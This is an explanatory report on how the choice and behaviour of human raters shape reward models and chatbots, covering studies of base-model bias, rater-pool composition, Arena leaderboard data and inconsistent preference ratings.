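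To interpret the scores, they used a word list compiled by psychologists. Some of its words concern "agency", or individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and others concern "communion", or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

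Different raters don't explain this. Earlier work by some of the same researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying Llama and Gemma models before any preference training.

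The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma pair kept a striking gap after more than 630,000, though this may be because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

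Training combines the chatbot's starting probabilities with the reward model's scores, so the base model can affect the finished chatbot through both. If the chatbot and the reward model are both built on Llama, a leaning toward "Freedom" enters from each of them.

This is the best evidence that a company could recruit a perfectly representative pool and still not get a model that reflects it. But it doesn't show that the choice of raters matters little, because Christian and colleagues compared base models, not groups of raters. They also tested mostly single words, though earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. And 100,000 comparisons is a small number for consumer channels, where that many answers would cost $400 at Rapidata's starting price. If that much data can make two models more similar, it matters who supplied it.

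### Three things a rater can be for

Whether a pool of raters should be representative depends on why the company is asking them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

A rater in the first role applies the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to look at. OpenAI treated its InstructGPT contractors largely this way when it favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers. If the designers think such a rater judged an answer wrongly, they have no reason to keep the rating. They should pick raters likely to judge as they would, and a representative sample of the public would do this job worse.

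In the second role, a rater gives evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. For a fact, such as how many ducks are in a picture or whether a dose of medicine is safe, the company needs people who can count or who know about medicine. To learn what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive, the company can ask people who know the community's views well, or it can poll the community, which requires a representative sample.

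Raters with authority give the company a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a "mini-legislature". He thinks a lone rater lacks this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to let them decide.

| The rater's role | Whom to choose | Does the pool need to be representative? | What disagreement means |
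|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | No | Usually a mistake |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | No | Usually a mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views | Yes, if it is a cross-section | Part of the answer |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative group | Yes | Something to settle by a fair procedure |

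The view that the choice of raters matters little works well for the first two rows. A developer that has written down its policy, or wants a correct tax return, can ignore the composition of the public. The view works badly for the other two rows, where supporters of consumer channels make their largest claims. When Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy, he claims something like authority for its voters. They don't meet Coyne's conditions, because they chose themselves and the labs that buy the results can ignore them.

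The roles also need different quality checks. Coyne points out that measuring agreement between raters makes sense when there is a right answer, but not when the aim is to record a range of views. Rapidata's check questions can catch raters who aren't paying attention. But if a platform scored people the same way on questions of taste, it would remove those with unusual tastes and count that as an improvement in quality.

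Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing raters separately for each. For a chatbot's answer about chest pain, doctors could judge whether it is correct, trained contractors could judge whether it follows company policy, and a cross-section of patients could judge whether it frightened them. A single vote on "which answer is better" mixes all three judgments, so the company can't tell which of them a rater had in mind.

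### Taste, tone and kindness

Nobody has written down what makes one picture more attractive than another, or which of two synthetic voices a Serbian listener would prefer. Companies still buy these judgments from crowds. They would have little reason to place their largest orders with Rapidata if a document could supply the answers.

A believer in written principles could reply that these are matters of taste and have little to do with values. That is mostly fair for pictures, but tone is harder to separate from values. Someone who compares a blunt and a gentle answer about a failed exam is judging both style and how a chatbot should treat a person who is upset.

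OpenAI's recent changes make this point matter in practice. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that tone and style can be difficult to convey in prose. In October it dropped most of the Spec's style rules, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The models still have to answer in some style, and when users don't ask for one, it comes from whatever training rewarded, which human votes may have helped determine.

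Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of what OpenAI removed was more than style. The deleted material included kindness, curiosity and an instruction to love humanity. If he is right, OpenAI has removed some values from the spec, and raters could have more say over them.

### What the principles leave open

Written principles also don't fully settle hard cases. OpenAI cites "Be honest" as a good value that is not a complete decision procedure, and compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law to interpret it. It also accepts that training can never cover every situation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. Anthropic relies on interpretation even more openly. It replaced its constitution's list of separate principles with longer explanations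 because it wants Claude to use judgment in situations that no rule covers.

With AI feedback, the judge model has to supply that interpretation. If it is instructed to prefer the more caring answer, its idea of caring comes partly from the text it was first trained on and partly from later training. For the chatbots that companies use as judges, that later training has usually included human preferences. Anthropic trained its first models on ratings that came mostly from a few crowdworkers, and trained later models partly on data that earlier models had produced. Some of those workers' taste may therefore have survived several generations of Claude, or it may have faded almost completely, but nobody has published a measurement of how much remains.

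### A few human labels behind millions of AI ones

The AI company Skywork provides the clearest public example of how human and AI judgments are now combined. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) considered public preference datasets large but unreliable. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million to train a family of reward models.

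Liu and colleagues began with a small set of comparisons that people checked carefully. For each comparison, an AI model drafted a guideline on how to judge it, and human raters edited the guideline and made the decision. The raters had to use a search engine for factual claims. They could consult chatbots but not let them decide. Liu and colleagues call these labels "gold" and the labels that AI models produce "silver".

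The next part ran in eight rounds. In each one, a reward model trained on the silver labels and took a test on the gold ones. Where it did badly, the researchers looked for similar comparisons in the unchecked pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number they fetched was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

For each comparison that the reward model got wrong, the researchers added eight similar ones. They added four if the model got it right with a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability was 0.95. Several AI models then labelled the new comparisons after seeing similar ones that people had judged, and the researchers combined the models' labels.

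This produced about a million comparisons. For the tens of millions that remained, Liu and colleagues collected no new human judgments and used AI models and the reward models from the first stage to decide which labels to keep and which to redo. They had put all the human-labeled comparisons into the first stage, so humans never judged the great majority of the final 26 million.

One of the smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 across seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. When the researchers left out parts of the procedure to see what each contributed, they found that the human labels were important. One of the seven tests also relied on people, using votes from Arena's visitors to measure how well a reward model predicts human preferences.

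Skywork's method supports the claim that companies need fewer human judgments than before. But it also gives each remaining judgment more influence, because the AI judges copy the pattern in the human examples and apply it millions of times. If the people who checked the gold set shared a dislike of blunt answers, another ten million AI labels would only repeat that bias.

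## Does the make-up of the rater pool change what a reward model learns?

Skywork's method can let the preferences of a few raters shape millions of labels, but this matters only if other raters would have chosen differently. The effect of a skewed pool depends on how much its make-up differs from the public's and how much the groups in it disagree.

### Two age groups and two answers

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Adults under 35 prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and older adults prefer it 30% of the time. In the population, 35% of adults are under 35. If the raters match the population, A's share of the vote is

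0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.44

In an app pool where 80% of raters are under 35, it is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

Each age group votes as before, but now A wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. A trails B by 0.24 points in the first case and leads by 0.49 in the second.

The table shows what happens next if the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time and training reaches the ideal result. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

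| | Pool that matches the population | App pool |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' votes for A | 44% | 62% |
| A's score minus B's | −0.24 | +0.49 |
| Chatbot gives A, with β = 1 | 44% | 62% |
| Chatbot gives A, with β = 0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| Chatbot gives A, with β = 0.1 | 8% | 99% |

The shift in votes equals the error in the pool's make-up (80% minus 35%, or 45 points) multiplied by the difference between the groups (40 points), which comes to 18 points. If the groups had differed by only 4 points, the same pool would have shifted the vote by less than 2 points.

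### Why training widens a majority

The raters split their votes, but training maximises the average score instead of reproducing that split. With the app pool, the average score rises by the same amount each time the chatbot swaps a B for an A, whether it already gives A 10% of the time or 90%. Only the penalty limits the shift towards A. When β is small, the chatbot has to move a long way before the penalty outweighs the gain, and nothing in the objective makes it stop at 62%.

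In the ideal case, the chatbot's odds of giving A are the raters' odds of preferring A raised to the power 1/β. If raters prefer A 62% of the time and β = 0.1, the chatbot's odds are (0.62/0.38)¹⁰, or about 134 to one.

Small errors in the pool therefore matter most when the public is closely divided. For example, in the imaginary pool of 32 million, an error of 3.1 points led the chatbot to give one answer 78% of the time.

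The change in rater pool affects users less than the jump from 8% to 99% suggests. With the representative pool and β = 0.1, members of the public would get the answer they prefer about 55% of the time, compared with 44% with the app pool. A single policy for everybody gives many people an answer they don't prefer, whichever answer it favours. A chatbot that used each user's age group to choose its answer could reach 70%.

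Real chatbots are much less divided than people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models 2,262 short dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. They told the models to commit to one of two actions and drew 20 answers from each model per dilemma. Where people were split about evenly, a model's answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so switching chatbots would not give a user much variety. The experiment doesn't show how much of this agreement comes from preference training and how much from the text the models first learned from.

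### With three or more answers, the scores follow a voting rule

When there are only two answers, the one with more votes gets the higher score. With more answers, the winner is harder to predict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees. A rater's age or income is hidden context, and so is the way the rater understood the instructions. They proved that a single reward fitted to such mixed data ranks answers by their Borda count, which works like this:

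Borda count of A = the average, over the other answers, of the share of raters who prefer A

(Their definition divides slightly differently, but it gives the same order.) The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

At the best fit, the number of wins that the scores predict for each answer equals the number it actually had. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, and so more predicted wins. The order of the scores therefore has to match the order of the average win rates.

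In a three-answer version of the wine-stained jumper example, answer A has three short steps, B has the same steps plus some chemistry, and C has only the chemistry. Suppose 60% of raters are practical and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% are curious and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
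| A: steps | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: steps and chemistry | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: chemistry | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40, but B has the best average and so gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A. The reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. With β = 0.1 and an even start, the ideal trained chatbot would give B about 95% of the time.

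If the company had left C out, A would have won. So C can decide the contest between A and B even though every rater prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

This outcome may be reasonable. Every rater ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last, so a sensible committee might well pick B. The problem is that the company may not realise it has adopted a voting rule.

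The make-up of the pool still matters under this rule. When the data includes only A and B, A wins if practical raters make up more than half the pool. Adding C raises that threshold to two thirds.

Real reward models will follow the rule only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write any number of answers and keeps changing while the company collects data.

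### Votes don't record how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a different problem. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. The company asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

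Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. (The points are invented.) The average effect of mentioning it is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

Mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but raters vote against it 80 to 20. A more representative pool would help only if it changed the majority. If poor students are also a minority of all applicants, even a perfectly representative pool would vote against mentioning the grant.

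Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because choosing one of two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred it. The scores still put answers in the right order when the disagreement behaves like random noise with the same spread for every answer. The problem is therefore mainly with answers that matter far more to one group than to another.

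Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings could hand control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### How far groups differ in practice

The 40-point gap between young and old in the first example was hypothetical. The best data on real gaps in chatbot preferences come from Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to raters whose demographics it knows. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for a project called HUMAINE. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three messages, participants said which model was better overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie. The researchers then ranked 28 models, adjusting the results to census figures.

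They then measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came top among them in both countries.

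A shift of 2.8 places out of 28 may be smaller than it sounds, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, and a tiny change in votes could move one of them several places. Each of the 22 demographic groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or fewer than 200 per model on average, so some of the movement must be chance. But chance doesn't easily explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity or politics. App pools probably lean young, so age is also the difference that should worry their customers most.

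Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, which left the groups little to disagree about. When choosing an overall winner, they declared a tie 10% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out qualities like safety. To learn whether old and young people differ on safety, a company would have to ask about situations where safety is at stake.

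Arena's votes also differ between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how often two groups would pick opposite winners from the same pair of models, and reports substantial disagreement.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta looked at values more directly. They had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. Most sets of answers contrasted religion and tradition with secular reasoning, or economic and physical security with self-expression.

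People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the five countries looked much alike. This was surprising because Zhang and colleagues had taken both contrasts from the World Values Survey, where the contrasts explain a lot of the variation between countries. But the survey covers topics such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. The researchers think the countries looked similar in their study because its requests were ordinary and non-political.

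The countries differed, however, in how often they picked the ordinary Llama answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main comparison because the Llama answers leaned toward one side and would have skewed the results. The finding that countries are alike is therefore based on only 39% of the Americans' choices. The 26-point gap between Americans and Indians may reflect the quality of the translations or a taste for a certain style rather than values. Either way, it would change the result for a company that trains on such votes.

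### Evidence that groups agree

Taubenfeld and colleagues provide the main contrary evidence. They collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters, ten per dilemma. For each personality trait, they calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that expressed it. Americans and people in England both chose the assertive action 49% of the time, as did both men and women. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for people aged 45 to 54.

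Under-35s chose the empathetic action about 5 points more often than older people. A gap of that size would do little harm in most pools. For the 80% young pool in the first example, the shortcut gives a shift of a little over 2 points. That would be unnoticeable on most questions, but on an evenly split question, an ideal training run with β = 0.1 could still turn it into a clear lean toward one answer.

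However, these averages over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreement. If young people chose empathy in one dilemma and detachment in the next, and older people did the reverse, both groups would average 50%. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to check for this. Most of the raters also came from the United States and Britain, so the study provides little evidence about how Brazilians or Indians would answer.

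| Task | Who differed, and by how much |
|---|---|
| Chatting with two models and picking the better one (Petrova and colleagues) | Average change in rank of 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity |
| Picking among answers that express different values (Zhang and colleagues) | Individuals differed widely, countries hardly at all |
| Picking Llama's ordinary answer over the alternatives (Zhang and colleagues) | From 35% in India to 61% in the United States |
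| Choosing between two actions in a dilemma (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | Averages at most 6 points apart by age, 4 by nationality and 2 between men and women |

On this evidence, a customer who wants answers to practical questions can worry less about who the raters are. The choice of raters carries more risk for conversation style, especially across ages, and probably for questions about faith, family or politics, judging by the World Values Survey.

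Quotas by country would miss the wide differences within each country. For example, a pool could have the right number of Italians but too few religious ones.

### Raters can only choose from what they see

Even when a pool includes the right people, they may have no way to express their preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the vote looks the same as anyone else's.

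Models' answers often seem to lean toward the same values. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on the everyday requests from their survey. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned toward tradition, or none that leaned toward security.

They then tested whether this limits what a model can learn, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. PRISM was a serious attempt to recruit a broad pool of raters. Its 1,500 raters, who include American and British subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, made 27,172 comparisons among answers from 21 models, often in conversations about values. But only one person rated each prompt, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

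Zhang and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that consistently favoured one set of values, such as traditional ones, in effect creating a rater pool in which everyone agreed. They trained two Llama models on these choices without using a reward model, then checked whether the trained models expressed the favoured values more than the originals did.

The trained versions won about half the time, no better than chance, both with PRISM's own answers and with four ordinary answers from a single model. When the researchers told the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and repeated the training, the trained versions won about 70% to 90% of the time.

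The same AI judge made the choices and scored the results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the comparison between the sets of answers is convincing, because nothing else changed. A unanimous pool had almost no effect when the answers were alike and a large effect when they differed. A company could therefore spend a great deal on recruiting religious raters and learn almost nothing from them if it never showed them a religious answer.

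Zhang and colleagues used the new way of writing answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its 3,603 raters, from the same five countries as the survey, made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A data company hired the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree and by how much.

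In an ad-replacement task, the customer supplies the answers that raters choose between. Even if the app reaches raters in many countries, whether they have anything to disagree about depends on those answers.

### Comparing finished reward models with the public

Another approach is to test whose opinions existing reward models resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does this for seven models that anyone can download. Elle gave each model survey questions with every possible answer, converted its scores into percentages and compared these with real people's answers. Most of the analysis uses 493 questions from Pew surveys, with respondents sorted into 60 overlapping groups by traits such as age, income and religion. She also compared the models with PRISM's raters.

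Among the reward models tested, how closely a model matched a group of people depended more on the model than on the group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored from 0.73 to 0.93 against PRISM's raters as a whole. But the order in which they matched the groups, from best to worst, was broadly similar. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, and people with strong political ideologies were among the worst.

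The early rater pools make it unlikely that these groups supplied the preference data. Nearly all of InstructGPT's raters, for example, had degrees. The match may instead arise because a reward model that has learned no clear preference gives the possible answers similar scores, which resemble the responses of an evenly divided group. Such a model would match any divided group well and any group with strong shared opinions badly, whoever the raters were. One of the seven models was also trained partly on GPT-4's judgments, which makes it even harder to trace its scores back to people.

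Elle's audit is useful for finding out which people a reward model fails to match, but it didn't vary the raters, so it can't show that different raters would have produced a different model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues came closer to such a test, though they varied the instructions instead of the people. Anthropic had asked raters to pick the more helpful answer in one part of its early dataset and the less harmful one in another. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They showed all three models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

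The judgments used to train a reward model can therefore change it a great deal. Two groups of raters whose ideas of "better" differed as much as these two instructions would presumably produce reward models that differed as much as these did. Young and old app users probably disagree much less on most questions, so this experiment is closer to an upper limit on the rater pool's effect than a forecast of it.

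### What one site's users can change

Arena gives some idea of what happens when companies pay close attention to one group of volunteers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Cohere, several universities and a research institute, examined two million of the site's contests. The researchers disclosed that Cohere builds models that compete on Arena. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 models with downloadable weights 29.7% between them, measured by the contests in which each company's models took part. A company that runs its own model sees all the questions users send to it, but not necessarily their votes.

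To measure how useful Arena's data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each on the same number of examples but with a different share from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. A GPT-4o model judged the copies' answers against those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
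|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became better at what Arena's users ask for, and its win rate rose by 112%, but its general knowledge declined slightly.

Arena replied that the experiment had little to do with its rankings, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. Arena's objection has some merit, since a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that voters would have noticed the same improvement in this one.

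The experiment is also limited as evidence about raters, because the models trained on examples from the site, not on a reward model fitted to its votes, and the gain may have come largely from familiar questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Arena's users also ask unusual questions. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Training on these users' questions would make a model better at serving people like them even if everyone voted the same way.

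Arena also disputed the figures on data access, saying that Singh and colleagues had put open models at 8.8% of the total when the right figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. The smaller number covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

Meta provided a clearer case of a company building for voters. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The version Meta entered on the public leaderboard came second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters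 had seen.

Meta evidently believed it knew what Arena's voters liked, and the ranking suggests it was right. It is less clear that other people wanted the emoji-heavy style, since Meta left it out of the model it released.

In a post introducing the company, LMArena approved of AI companies learning from its voters, calling it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models fit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if those people resemble the rest of the public, or if the questions are ones most people agree on.

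Arena's later rules deal mainly with fairness between companies. In its reply to the paper, Arena planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it collected 2,000 new votes. Arena has also published a log of changes to its ranking method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but a company can still tune a model to Arena's voters if it releases that same model to everyone else.

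## Do quick, rewarded answers show what people value?

Companies that study Arena's votes assume that a vote expresses a preference. This must often be true, since Meta could predict what Arena's voters would like. But people shown two answers will nearly always pick one, even if they have no view and would pick the other tomorrow.

Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. Later researchers suggested that people answer without an opinion because they want to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. If many taps in a dataset are non-attitudes, recruiting a more representative pool does little good, because those taps don't reflect anyone's opinion.

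### Four kinds of answer

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research and argue that preference data has the same problem. They sort raters' responses into four types.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Exclude it or count it for less |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
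| Measurement artifact | Confusion, or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

To tell the types apart, researchers check whether a person's answers change when they shouldn't. They can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare the person's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these tests detects when people understand a question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may still answer consistently.

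Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people from Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

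In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated an identical answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could reasonably see as either balanced or evasive.

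These proportions cover only ratings that changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and similar small talk, so they classified every inconsistent rating of such content as a non-attitude.

The rewording test used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

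### What the filtering result means

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgment on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The appendix suggests smaller effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in a random set of requests of the same size

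A result near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across random requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

For the verdicts, they simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters changed only the 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

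Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so someone who rates a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 can look less consistent on this measure than someone who rates both 90. Filtering may therefore remove some people who read the requests carefully, and it would tend to keep people who treat a whole theme as harmful.

The study also provides little direct evidence about app raters. None of its participants was answering to skip an advertisement, and they scored answers instead of choosing between two. A person who scores two answers 60 and 45 one day and 85 and 70 the next looks inconsistent but would choose the same answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

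App raters could be less consistent because they have less time. Rapidata gives each session 25 seconds for all its tasks. But it also tells customers to ask short questions with one criterion, which should leave less room for confusion than a 100-point scale of harm.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is closer to ordinary preference data. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers and had to explain their choice on half the comparisons. On four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People objected to only 9% of these switches.

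One rater chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The result shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference, though not that the original choice was meaningless. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and 40% showed some awareness of it at some point. More worryingly, the raters agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%.

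These were paid workers at desktop computers, with no game to get back to, so unstable judgments are also a problem for older ways of collecting preference data.

Survey researchers have a related concern that people put in little effort and take the first acceptable option, and the pull of the first-listed answer in Mercer's survey suggests that this happens. Rapidata's minimum answering time stops people from tapping instantly, but someone who waits three seconds may still not have looked at both pictures. A fast answer can still be a good one, since an obvious question needs little thought.

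### Whether rewards spoil the answers

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards crowd out people's own interest in a task. Its main evidence for this is an experiment that Mark Lepper and colleagues published in 1973 with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward, some got one as a surprise and some got nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one chose to draw less than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse.

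Psychologists have run many similar experiments and disagreed about what they show. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 studies in 1994 and concluded that rewards don't generally reduce interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 studies in 1999 and found that rewards do reduce interest when people expect a tangible reward for something they already find interesting.

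This limits how far the research applies to feedback tasks. Few people compare pictures of ducks for pleasure, so there is little interest for a reward to crowd out. The main effect in Lepper's experiment also appeared after the rewards had stopped, whereas an app can keep offering them at every break. Santy and colleagues present no new data and cite several studies that support the usual view that better pay brings more effort. Rewards could plausibly make preference data worse, but this is unproven, and no commercial feedback platform has published an experiment that varies the reward and measures how stable people's preferences are.

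A simpler problem is that players who answer a question to skip an advertisement get the same reward however little they think about their answer, and answering fast gets them back to the game sooner. Yupp's scratch cards had a similar weakness, since they seemed to give larger rewards for ticking extra boxes.

Santy and colleagues also object to splitting work into tiny, repetitive tasks, which they think separates people from the purpose of the work. A player who answers three questions is unlikely to find them monotonous, but may know even less than a contractor about what the answers are for.

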